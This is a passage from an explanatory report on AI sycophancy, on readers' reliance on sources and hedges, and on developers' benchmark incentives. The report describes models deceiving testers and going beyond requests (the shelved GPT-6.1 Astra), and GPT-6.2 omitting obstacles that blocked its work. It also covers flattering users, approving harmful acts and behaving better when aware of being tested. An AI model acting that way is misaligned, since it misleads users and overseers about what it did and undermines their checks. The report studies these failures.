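| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Both Llama models gave in to groundless pressure more often than they accepted evidence. All four models accepted evidence less often when the user presented it as their own opinion, as a student often would.

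Ma and colleagues then trained each model with preference pairs that rewarded holding firm. The clearest trade-off came from Llama-3.1-8B on the claims to verify. Yielding fell by 32.9 percentage points, but updating fell by 53.7 points with a reference note and by 48.9 when the note was presented as the user's opinion. Before training, the model had accepted about 80% of the reference notes. For readers who bring good evidence, *r* in the earlier formula (the share of challenges that end in a repair) would fall from about 0.8 to about 0.26.

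The table shows what would happen with 1,000 such claims if every right answer received a groundless objection and every wrong answer received a reference note. The numbers are approximate because they combine the model's starting rates with changes that Ma and colleagues measured on a separate set of questions.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Right at first | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Right at the end |
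| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before extra training | 626 | 571 | 299 | 354 |
| Trained to hold firm | 555 | 324 | 117 | 348 |
| Trained for both | 652 | 422 | 281 | 511 |

Training the model to hold firm kept many right answers from being changed, but it also prevented a similar number of corrections. It made the model's first answers less accurate too, and the final number of right answers hardly changed. Training the model on examples of both holding firm and accepting corrections did much better.

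Joint training didn't always work this well. In seven of the 16 combinations of four models and four datasets, the two behaviours didn't improve together. Qwen3 accounted for three of the seven. It had yielded least to begin with, and training it only to hold firm made it yield more on all four datasets.

Training only for updating raised Llama-3.1-8B's use of reference notes on the mathematical problems by 15.0 points, but it also raised the model's yielding to pressure by 11.7 points. Ma and colleagues also found trade-offs when they fine-tuned on good replies and when they used steering.

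The trade-off is common but not universal. Training to hold firm reduced yielding in 12 combinations, and nine of those also showed some loss of updating. A few of the losses were small. In one case, one measure of updating fell by 1.2 points while the other rose by 5. On obscure facts, Llama-3.1-8B's yielding fell by 41.9 points and both measures of updating rose by about 10.

### Why the two behaviours move together

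To find an explanation, Ma and colleagues estimated how much each component inside the models contributed to the response to pressure and to the response to evidence. They checked the estimates by copying the activations of the selected components from a conversation with pressure or evidence into one without it. Copying activations from 5,000 components reproduced between 63% and 85% of the shift in the model's preference between the right and wrong answers, while using randomly chosen components had almost no effect.

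Yielding and updating shared many of these components. On TruthfulQA, between 32 and 45 of the 50 most important neurons for yielding were also among the 50 most important for updating. Their steering directions were also similar, with a cosine of about 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Steering a model away from yielding therefore tends to steer it away from updating too.

The overlap may be exaggerated, because Ma and colleagues compared both pressure and evidence with a conversation in which the user sent no second message. Some of the shared activity could be the model's response to any second message. Huang and Cai's neutral remark would be a better baseline.

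If the two directions overlap only partly, developers should be able to remove the shared part and steer with what remains. When Ma and colleagues tried this on TruthfulQA, the number of settings that improved updating without increasing yielding rose from 5 to 10 out of 36. The best results were modest, and one of them came from Gemma without removing the shared part. This is some evidence that developers can separate the two behaviours, but the method is not yet reliable.

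It is hard to know how far these results apply to frontier models, which are much larger than the models Ma and colleagues tested, are trained differently, and may represent pressure and evidence more separately. Even among the small models, the same training helped Llama and harmed Qwen3, so size isn't the only factor. The notes in the experiment always supported the right answer, whereas real users also bring bad sources, which a good model has to judge. Yao and colleagues found that a user's claim had similar effects in larger open models, with up to 72 billion parameters, but they placed the claims in the question and didn't test whether training a large model to resist them would make it less able to update.

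### Instructions instead of training

Bhalla and Gligorić found that telling a model not to be sycophantic was unreliable. They added that instruction to debate questions, such as whether video games make children smarter. The instruction made Llama 4 Scout agree with users more, and it sometimes made Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lean against the user, so their answers still depended on the user's opinion.

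A longer procedure worked better. Bhalla and Gligorić showed each model ten worked examples, then had it go through these steps:

1. Identify what the user is suggesting.
2. Consider the answer if the user had suggested the opposite.
3. Answer from general knowledge.
4. Answer as if the user had suggested nothing.
5. Weigh these and give a final answer.

When users sounded certain, the procedure reduced Claude Opus 4.6's score from 1.40 to 0.02. A score of 1.40 means the model said yes about 25 times as often when the user leaned towards yes. The procedure also brought most of the other models close to zero, but it pushed Claude Haiku 4.5 further below zero, to −0.37. Bhalla and Gligorić also gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicit evidence for or against a claim, and it still responded to that evidence. This is encouraging, but they checked only one model, on yes-or-no questions that have no agreed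 answer.

Tests on factual questions show another drawback. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading Chinese models, Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao, on 12,165 yes-or-no questions drawn from real searches. The models could also answer "uncertain". The table shows the results when the user stated a belief and the researchers then added instructions to judge the facts independently.

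| Model | User's belief | Right, without the instructions | Right, with them | Wrong, without | Wrong, with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, with reasoning | False | 56.1% | 63.3% | 41.4% | 33.5% |
| Qwen, with reasoning | True | 71.0% | 64.4% | 25.7% | 31.3% |
| Doubao, without reasoning | False | 42.1% | 37.8% | 21.6% | 12.3% |
| Doubao, without reasoning | True | 52.7% | 42.5% | 15.5% | 10.2% |

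The instructions raised Qwen's accuracy when users were wrong and lowered it by almost as much when users were right. By these figures, the instructions would raise its overall accuracy only if users were wrong at least 48% of the time. A user's unsupported opinion can be informative, even though it isn't the kind of evidence Ma and colleagues supplied, and the instructions made Qwen less able to benefit from it.

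Doubao became less accurate in both cases because it answered "uncertain" more often, but it also made fewer errors. If one point were subtracted for each wrong answer, its score with false beliefs would rise from 20.5 to 25.5 per 100 questions instead of falling.

Letting the models reason before they answered didn't solve the problem. When they did, they were less likely to change a right answer to "uncertain", but more likely to go from an uncertain answer to agreeing with a false belief, which Qwen did 56% of the time.

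### What developers report about current models

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. That is a good sign because Sonnet 4.6 was already the least responsive to users' leanings of the six models that Bhalla and Gligorić tested on the Reddit quarrels. The card also includes a reservation about "wet blanket" responses, so Anthropic is watching for faults in the other direction too. It describes Sonnet 5 as less well aligned overall than Anthropic's more capable recent models in the Opus and Mythos classes.

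A drop in sycophancy does not show whether the model still accepts corrections. To show that, a developer would need to report both of Ma and colleagues' rates, preferably with evidence of varying quality.

Huang and Cai's results suggest that developers should also test each released model separately. Models trained from the same pretrained base often gave in on different questions. In the peanut example, a contrary opinion raised Hermes 3's chance of abandoning its verdict from 12% to 94%, but raised the chance for Meta's own model from the same base only from 49% to 60%.

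Huang and Cai identified the 20% of questions on which the released 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 was most sensitive to pressure. A list predicted from an earlier checkpoint of the same model, taken after preference training, was 90% correct, while a list predicted from a sibling model was 50% correct. Outside testers usually have no access to the earlier checkpoint, so they have to search for weak points in the released model directly.

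## Whether readers use sources, warnings and disagreement

To catch a wrong answer, a reader has to open the cited page, notice a warning or question the answer, but people seldom open the page. In browsing records from 900 Americans, about 1% of visits to a Google page with an AI summary led to a click on one of the summary's sources. Warnings have a much stronger effect, but they help only if the model attaches them to the answers that need them. Disagreement is harder to use, because people tend to prefer chatbots that side with them and argue less with an AI than with a person.

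### How often people open a source

The browsing records come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*. The 900 adults had agreed to install an app that tracked the pages they visited. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches, and 18% of these produced an AI summary.

| What the user did next | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
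| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source in the summary | 1% | |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

There were plenty of sources to click. The typical summary was only 67 words long, and 88% of summaries cited at least three sources.

The table doesn't show that summaries caused people to click less. Google produced a summary for 60% of searches that began with a question word and 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who types a question may want only a short answer. Pew also reran the searches in April to see which ones produced summaries, so some users may have seen a different page in March.

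The 1% figure doesn't depend on that comparison, but it doesn't measure how often people check claims they doubt. Few people would open a source to confirm a film's running time, but a nursing student looking up a dose may be more likely to. Pew also counted only clicks on the first three sources in each summary. Still, if readers acted on 1% of signals instead of the 30% in the earlier invented example, more than 99 of its 100 errors would remain, compared with 86. At this rate, about 99 readers in 100 would never see the contradictions that Walters and colleagues found on pages cited for outdated answers.

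Axios points out that checking AI's work can use up the hours that AI was supposed to save. It also mentions a March 2026 paper on service workers who didn't check what AI had written for them, mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. If that is the reason, an employer could get workers to check more by reviewing a sample of their work, without changing the software.

Sources that readers don't open might even do harm. Marchal and colleagues noted that the presence of an explanation can raise trust, and a row of links could do the same. Pew's records can't be used to test this, because they show what people clicked, not what they believed. If links do reassure people who never open them, a citation that doesn't support its claim is worse than no citation.

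### How hedged wording changes reliance

Readers can see the words "I'm not sure" without opening a source. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on answers introduced by different phrases.

| Phrase before the answer | How often people relied on it |
| --- | --- |
| I'm not completely sure, maybe it's | 0% |
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| While there is some uncertainty, I would guess | 16% |
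| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I would answer it's | 68% |
| I'm pretty certain it's | 80% |
| I am certain it's | 96% |

These percentages and the others in the list are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase. With so few responses, chance could explain part of the gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty certain", but not the gap between 4% and 68%. Every phrase that brought reliance down to 8% or less also contained "maybe", so the test can't show how much of the effect came from "not sure" alone.

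A warning this strong is useful only if it is attached to the answers people shouldn't rely on. The table compares four ways of placing the hedge, using the earlier example of 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrong, and assuming that people rely on 4% of hedged answers and 68% of the rest. The last two use flags from the earlier sections: the invented ones, and the weaker ones based on the small model trained to state its confidence.

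| Answers that carry the hedge | Wrong answers relied on | Right answers relied on | Share of relied-on answers that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68 | 612 | 10% |
| All | 4 | 36 | 10% |
| 60 wrong, 90 right | 30 | 554 | 5% |
| 60 wrong, 290 right | 30 | 426 | 6.5% |

When a model hedges every answer, readers accept almost none of its errors, but only because they mostly ignore the model. The answers they do accept are as likely to be wrong as before. When the model hedges selectively, the answers readers accept are half as likely to be wrong, and readers still use most of the right ones. Experiments on warnings need to measure reliance on right and wrong answers separately, because an overall drop in reliance is consistent with either outcome.

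The calculation also assumes that people keep responding to the hedge in the same way, but they would probably learn to ignore it if false alarms were frequent.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) examines whether better wording can help people judge when to trust a model's answers. It uses two measures to compare people's confidence in those answers with the model's own confidence. The calibration gap is how much further people's confidence is from the model's true accuracy than the model's own confidence is. The discrimination gap is how much worse people are than the model at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

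In the first experiment, people read the models' ordinary explanations. In the second, they read explanations in different styles, and the researchers then applied a rule that selected the style according to the model's confidence. Both gaps narrowed for all three models tested. The statistical evidence that discrimination improved was very strong in two parts of the experiment (more than 100 to 1 in favour) and moderate in the third (about 6 to 1). People's confidence generally remained less well calibrated than the models' own.

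People got better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which is stronger evidence for uncertainty flags than a fall in reliance would be. But the rule chose the wording based on the model's internal confidence, and ordinary chatbots may not do that. Phrases like "I'm fairly sure" don't help readers judge an answer if a chatbot uses them regardless of its confidence.

A hedge can also help without changing anyone's answer. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) distinguishes a "belief switch", where someone abandons their original position, from a "belief shift", where they only become more or less sure of it. A student who still thinks the limit is 6 g but is less certain may go and look it up. A test that recorded only final answers would miss this if it ended before the student could check.

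### How often chatbots take the user's side

A chatbot can also alert people to a mistake by disagreeing with them, but on personal matters many chatbots rarely do. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared 11 models with human advisers on 3,027 requests for personal advice. The human replies came from professional columnists and popular Reddit comments. Another language model judged whether each reply approved of what the user had done or planned to do. The researchers excluded replies that took no clear position and calculated the share of the rest that approved.

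The paper summarises the result as AI affirming users "49% more often than humans", and Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* repeats it as "49 percent more likely". The number is a difference in percentage points. Human advisers approved in 39% of cases, so a rate 49% higher would be 58%. But the paper's chart puts the models 38 to 55 percentage points above the human rate, as The Decoder correctly reports. The counts in a preprint that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) posted under the same title confirm this. The models approved in 87% of cases on average, which is 48 points above the human rate and about 2.2 times as high.

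The usual wording therefore understates the result, although the method may overstate it by excluding replies that took no clear position. Those made up 57% to 86% of replies, depending on the model, and 68% of the human ones. If they are included, humans explicitly approved in 12% of cases, Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 18% and GPT-5 in 39%. All but two of the models still approved more often than people did. People who win votes on Reddit may also be blunter than a friend would be.

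Cheng and colleagues also tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They chose only posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the author in 51% of these cases. In one case, a visitor to a park without bins had hung bags of rubbish on a tree. The top human reply explained that the park had no bins because visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the visitor's intention to clean up "commendable".

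A third collection contained 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The models approved of the act in 47% of the cases where they took a clear position. By the preprint's counts, the rate ranged from 22% for Qwen2.5-7B to 71% for DeepSeek-V3, so this much approval is avoidable. The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, and the companies have since replaced many of the models.

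### What agreement does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts where Reddit users had blamed the person who posted. In one, a parent gave a cousin's daughter luxury gifts and upset the girl's mother. Each participant read a reply that either approved of the behaviour or criticised it. In the last experiment, people described a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had told the chatbot to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified.

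The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were, on a scale from 1 to 7, after an approving reply than after a critical one.

| Rating | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated author varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How far they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
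| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effects on judgement were smaller but still present when people discussed their own lives. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, and 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

In the second experiment, the researchers also tested a simple warning by telling some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants rated replies labelled as AI-written lower in quality and trusted them less, but approval influenced their judgement about as much either way. A label can therefore lower trust without reducing the influence of approval, which is another reason to measure what people do with an answer as well as what they think of its source.

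None of the experiments had a neutral chatbot, so they can't show how much of each difference came from approval making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them less sure. Cheng and colleagues say they tried neutral replies, but that people often took them as approval. In the live chats, the approving chatbot sided with users about as often as ordinary commercial models did, so that experiment roughly compares a normal chatbot with an unusually harsh one.

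It also isn't clear that the harsh chatbot improved people's judgement of their own conflicts. The researchers asked for conflicts in which either side might have a good case, and nobody checked who had been at fault. Some people may have apologised in their letters for things that weren't their fault. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of a failure to correct an error, because an independent group had already judged the person in them to be wrong.

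Similar effects may occur in politics. PsyPost reports a series of experiments, including two with 1,019 and 1,183 people, in which participants discussed political issues with agreeable or disagreeable chatbots. Talking with the agreeable ones made people's attitudes more extreme.

### What people choose when they can compare

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, each person saw only one kind of reply. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a test in which 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging system, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic system was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with 33% in an even split. The published test statistic implies that the other two systems got 125 and 102 votes, but doesn't show which system got which total.

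Those who chose the sycophantic system were more likely to say that it understood them best. They were also more likely than those who chose the challenging system to find their choice easy to talk to, and less likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. The groups didn't differ in how often they said their chosen system gave the most useful advice. Almost half the participants didn't choose the sycophantic system, so there is some demand for disagreement, but a company that wanted the most popular default would still choose the sycophantic one.

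In a 2026 experiment published in *Computers in Human Behavior*, Braden Hall and William Hart tested what people get from being challenged. The experiment is described in a Korean blog post, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees with them") (Lee, 2026). Each of 438 people picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots.

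| Chatbot | How people responded |
| --- | --- |
| Validated their view | Liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more willing to use it again |
| Challenged their view | Felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth |
| Popular model with its default settings | Similar to the chatbot that validated their view |

Hall and Hart measured how much people felt they had learned, not how much they had learned, so the results don't show that challenging chatbots teach better, as is sometimes claimed. People may have written longer replies because they were thinking harder, or only because they were defending themselves. The experiment also covered a single conversation on a single kind of problem. Its most useful finding may be that the default model was close to the validating version, since people who never change their settings will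 get the default.

Lee also cites a South Korean government survey of 1,019 people who had used generative AI in the past month. About 44% had used it for mental health or counselling. Of those, 18% (about 80 people) said they had made a major decision on the AI's advice, such as leaving a job or a partner. The survey doesn't show how often the AI simply agreed with them.

People could choose more wisely if they noticed when a chatbot was flattering them. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' research rated the approving and critical AIs as equally objective (Stanford, 2026). Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, says users know that models flatter people but don't realise that the flattery makes users more self-centred and dogmatic.

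*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) reports the same difficulty with practical problems. Twenty-four novices worked with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other, and rated both as highly helpful and reliable. Five noticed slight differences but put them down to factors such as tone, formatting or the depth of the explanations. Another saw that one chatbot gave more warnings about mistakes while the other "just validated my ideas", but thought the wording of the questions might be the reason. Half the participants had stories of real chatbots contradicting themselves to agree with users, so they knew about the problem in general but still had trouble recognising it during the study.

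### Noticing an error and objecting to it

People have to suspect that an answer is wrong before they can object to it. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial by Teng and colleagues with 111 medical students who had not yet begun clinical training. The students answered 25 multiple-choice questions about patients, like those in the US medical licensing exam. One group had no AI help, another received correct explanations from a language model, and the third received misleading explanations that sounded authoritative.

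The misleading explanations significantly lowered diagnostic accuracy compared with no help. The correct explanations, which experts had verified, did not improve it. Students' confidence rose with AI help, and those who received misleading explanations tended to be confident whether they were right or wrong. That removes the student's own sense that something needs checking, a signal that doesn't depend on the software.

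The trial doesn't justify concluding that correct explanations never help and misleading ones always hurt, which would mean that any tool that made mistakes did more harm than good. With about 37 students in each group, it was likely to detect a benefit only if the benefit was fairly large, roughly 0.65 standard deviations or more. It also tested students in an exam setting, where they had nobody to discuss the answers with. By contrast, when instructors at 19 universities built AI tools for their own courses, their students scored higher on later exams taken without AI.

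Ong and colleagues compare the trial with a survey that followed 372 senior medical students for 12 months while they used AI for diagnosis under the supervision of experienced doctors. Students who used AI more later reported understanding it better, and better understanding was associated with higher critical thinking scores. Ong and colleagues suggest that supervision and working actively through cases might explain the difference. The survey is weaker evidence than the trial because the students rated themselves and were not randomly assigned to use more or less AI.

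A larger set of experiments found similar trust in AI outside medicine. Ars Technica's article *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* reports results from 1,372 people and more than 9,500 trials. People accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time. Learners using the statistics chatbot described earlier had a similar chance, 15%, of reporting a planted error.

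Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, cite earlier research finding that learners miss such errors because they trust the chatbot too much, have too much to think about at once, or care more about finishing the task than learning from it. A warning is likely to help only with the first problem, and a student who is already overloaded may not have the attention to spare for it.

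Professional knowledge doesn't always help either. Axios describes a reporter who covered AI and lost his job for publishing quotes invented by an AI in a story about a rogue AI agent.

Even people who disagree with an AI often don't say so. Geoff Tomaino and a colleague had people talk with an AI that was trying to change their minds, telling some that it was a person and others that it was an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) reports that those who thought they were talking to an AI argued less. They used fewer words such as "but" and "however", gave fewer reasons for their own view, and ended up more persuaded.

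Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind and don't expect to change an AI's. Three further tests support this:

1. When the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, they argued more, and its advantage over a supposed human shrank.
2. Giving participants the explicit goal of persuading their partner had the same effect.
3. When participants received a one-way message and couldn't reply, the AI again lost its advantage.

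This suggests that telling users the model will reconsider if they give it a reason would be an easy way to get more objections. But more arguing doesn't always correct more errors. Tomaino also points out that arguing makes people harder to persuade, because they have to think of reasons for what they already believe. If a model says the paracetamol limit is 6 g, a student who has read that it is 4 g would benefit from arguing. But a student who is sure it is 6 g, and argues with a model that correctly says 4 g, may come away more convinced of the mistake. Asking the model for its source would let either student test the claim without having to defend a position.

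A model can also resist a user's objections. In the Harvard study of Boston Consulting Group consultants mentioned earlier, the more the consultants pushed back, the more the model flattered them and tried to persuade them in other ways. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". Axios doesn't report how often the consultants were right, which matters because a model should defend a correct answer. The flattery is a bad sign either way, since it gives the consultants no evidence about who is right.

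The small models that Ma and colleagues tested behaved very differently, and often abandoned right answers when challenged without evidence. A reader who objects in this way may therefore get a model that drops a right answer or one that defends a wrong answer. A nursing student cannot tell from either response which dose is safe, so the student still has to check the drug reference.

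## Whether developers will adopt these mechanisms consistently

The student can look up one dose, but the developer decides how to train the model, which tests it must pass and when to sell it. If Dan Klein is right that speed and user satisfaction compete with truth, we would expect companies to neglect accuracy whenever something else sells better. The record since 2025 only partly fits that prediction. OpenAI cancelled a model that deceived its testers, but also brought back a flattering one because customers missed it. Most well-known tests still give no credit for either a wrong answer or an honest "I don't know", and lawmakers have asked for very little that would change this. Much of the evidence concerns OpenAI, so it is a weaker guide to other developers.

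### What the scoreboards reward

In September 2025, OpenAI explained why models guess and warned that adding a few tests of uncertainty "on the side" would not be enough, because hundreds of other tests would still count only right answers.

Since then, some testers have started penalizing errors. Artificial Analysis lists about 40 tests on its website, and its descriptions of two of them mention a penalty for hallucination. One is AA-Omniscience, which subtracts a point for each wrong answer. The other is a set of 120 legal tasks from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. Three judges grade each document against a list of criteria. The current version also compares the document with its source files, and a document with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every criterion.

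| Test | Wrong answer | Declining to answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AA-Omniscience | Loses a point | Scores 0 |
| Harvey's legal tasks | A material hallucination forfeits all credit for the task | No stated credit |
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | Scores 0 | Scores 0 |

The legal rule gives a model good reason not to add an invented case to an adequate memo. It may do less to prevent guesses on points the memo needs. If the task requires a filing deadline that the model can't find, and leaving it out also forfeits the credit, the model loses nothing by making one up. To discourage that, the graders would have to give some credit for writing that the deadline wasn't in the files.

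Kalai and colleagues found that nine tests, including the three in the last row, give no credit for declining to answer. Humanity's Last Exam does report a calibration error beside each model's accuracy, but companies announcing a new model usually quote only the accuracy.

In 2025, OpenAI said that a few side tests would not be enough. *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 launch post for a new flagship model, offers a good way to check whether it followed its own advice. The post has 40 rows of test results, including one added side test, a hallucination rate. No row is labelled as a test of citations, calibration or sycophancy, and GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam appear as plain percentages.

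A company that reduces guessing may get little credit for it. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 51% for Astra, down from 92% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet Astra scored 61.2 on Artificial Analysis's overall index and Sol scored 60.9, because Astra had got worse at some other tasks. Astra also cost 75% more per task at maximum effort, so a customer who chose by the index and the price would have stayed with Sol, the model that guessed more.

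### A hallucination rate that changed twice

OpenAI published the Astra post shortly after 2 p.m. on 3 September, withdrew it, and republished it later that afternoon with different numbers. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compares archived copies of the page. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

| Archived copy | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Sol's rate divided by Astra's |
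| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2:23 to 3:11 p.m., 3 September | 4.2% | 12.2% | 2.9 |
| 5:20 p.m., 3 September | 2% | 9.4% | 4.7 |
| Evening of 4 September | 4.2% | 12.2% | 2.9 |

For part of the launch, then, Astra seemed to hallucinate almost five times less often than its predecessor, rather than about three times. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the surrounding software and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its "best estimate of available model performance".

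A change of 2.2 points is within that range, but that is not very reassuring when the whole figure is 4.2%. The margin of error depends on how many questions the test has. With 320 questions, a measured rate of 4.2% could easily be off by about 2 points through chance alone. With 5,000, the margin would be about half a point. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that Astra's system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) doesn't give the number of questions. Chance also seems unlikely to explain why both models' rates fell together and then returned to exactly their earlier values. A change in the test's settings or grading would explain this better, but OpenAI didn't say what it had changed.

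Reuel and Hardy suspect "benchmaxxing", or rerunning a test under different conditions to get the highest score. Some of the other changes to OpenAI's post fit that suspicion. During the afternoon, the score it listed for a rival, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, on a hard mathematics test fell from 87.8% to 78%. But two other Anthropic scores rose, and a later version of the post restored Fable's 87.8% in mathematics. The episode looks as much like a hurried launch as a deliberate attempt to mislead.

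It is also a small example of error correction working. The public archive let a reporter compare the versions, the reporter asked about them, and most of the disputed numbers were changed back. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation work at the data company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that companies should routinely report what changed in a test when they revise a score. OpenAI already attaches a change log to some documents, including its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). It could do the same for its launch posts, which customers are more likely to read.

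Even the restored figure is hard to use. OpenAI's 4.2% and Artificial Analysis's 51% are both called hallucination rates for the same model, but they measure different things. The 51% leaves out every question Astra got right. OpenAI's post doesn't define its figure, but lists it under "Alignment" and says elsewhere that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misstate its own capabilities. Since 12.2% is 2.9 times 4.2%, the test may measure false claims such as "I've saved the file" more than false claims about drug doses. OpenAI also gives no score for any rival, so a buyer can't use the figure to choose between companies.

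### When customers wanted the old model back

Users' preference for agreeable chatbots became a business problem for OpenAI in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. OpenAI had announced that GPT-5 was less sycophantic, and the share of sycophantic replies to prompts designed to elicit flattery had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6%. Many users found the new model cold, and some wrote that they had lost a friend.

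Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised paying subscribers they could have GPT-4o back. A week later the company made GPT-5 "warmer" and said its tests showed no rise in sycophancy. GPT-4o stayed available to subscribers until February 2026, when OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT and said only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

This is the clearest case of customers' preferences working against a correction. OpenAI had measured and reduced the problem, then restored the older model, GPT-4o, because people asked for it. But it offered GPT-4o only to subscribers and kept GPT-5 as the default. The 0.1% figure understates demand among people who could choose the old model, because it counts all users and only subscribers had that choice.

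The warmer GPT-5 is harder to judge, because a test for sycophancy alone could miss the kind of factual errors that Ibrahim and colleagues found in models trained for warmth.

### Stopping one release and patching the next

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It also went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them.

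OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra even though the model was supposed to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), and rivals were releasing new models every few weeks. OpenAI had promised in 2025 to let behavioural problems block a launch, and it blocked this one before customers had complained.

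Still, this case doesn't fully test whether a developer will put truth ahead of commercial goals, because the two largely agreed. A business that leaves an agent to work alone for hours won't keep paying for one that lies about the results. OpenAI also had GPT-6 Astra to sell, which it had launched less than four weeks earlier. A harder test would be a model that customers loved but that gave slightly more false answers than its predecessor. GPT-4o was closer to that case, and OpenAI kept selling it.

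OpenAI released its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November with a known fault. It and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but in two of them they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI calls this "blocker deception" in the system card.

Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks an agent to compare the paracetamol limit in three drug references, and one of them won't open. The agent's report should include that failure. If the agent relies on the other two references without mentioning it, the dose may still be right, but the pharmacist has no signal that part of the check never happened. Of the faults in this section, leaving out a failed check most directly affects *s*, the share of errors that come with a signal.

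OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that added instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. This partial remedy was quick and useful, but the instructions are part of Codex, not the model. A hospital that built its own tool on GPT-6.2 would have to write and test its own instructions. In Moon's experiments, small changes in wording had large effects, so instructions written for one product may not work as well in another.

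### Whether gains last

In September, OpenAI's launch post said that GPT-6 Astra "sets new marks in transparent user communication". Less than eleven weeks later, its successor did worse at telling users about obstacles. The hallucination rate may also have worsened. Artificial Analysis had measured a large fall in the rate for GPT-6 Astra, but the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 reported in *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026) (roughly, "Scores soar, real tests flop") that developers who tried GPT-6.2 complained that its rate had risen. These complaints are weak evidence because they came in the first hours after the launch, and people with bad experiences are more likely to post.

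Other gains have lasted for at least one generation. Anthropic reported less sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 than in Sonnet 4.6. But a developer usually changes many things between versions, and an improvement in one kind of honesty can disappear unless someone tests for it at every release. Customers know about the setback on omitted obstacles because OpenAI tested for it.

Test results may also become harder to believe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes from the system card that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra had. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time, and concludes that OpenAI is losing ground if it only matches the earlier scores. That may be too strong, since a model that behaved perfectly whenever it noticed a test would not have been caught leaving out obstacles. But if a model is even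 somewhat more careful during tests, the published scores will overstate how well it behaves, and comparisons with an older, less test-aware model will favour the newer one.

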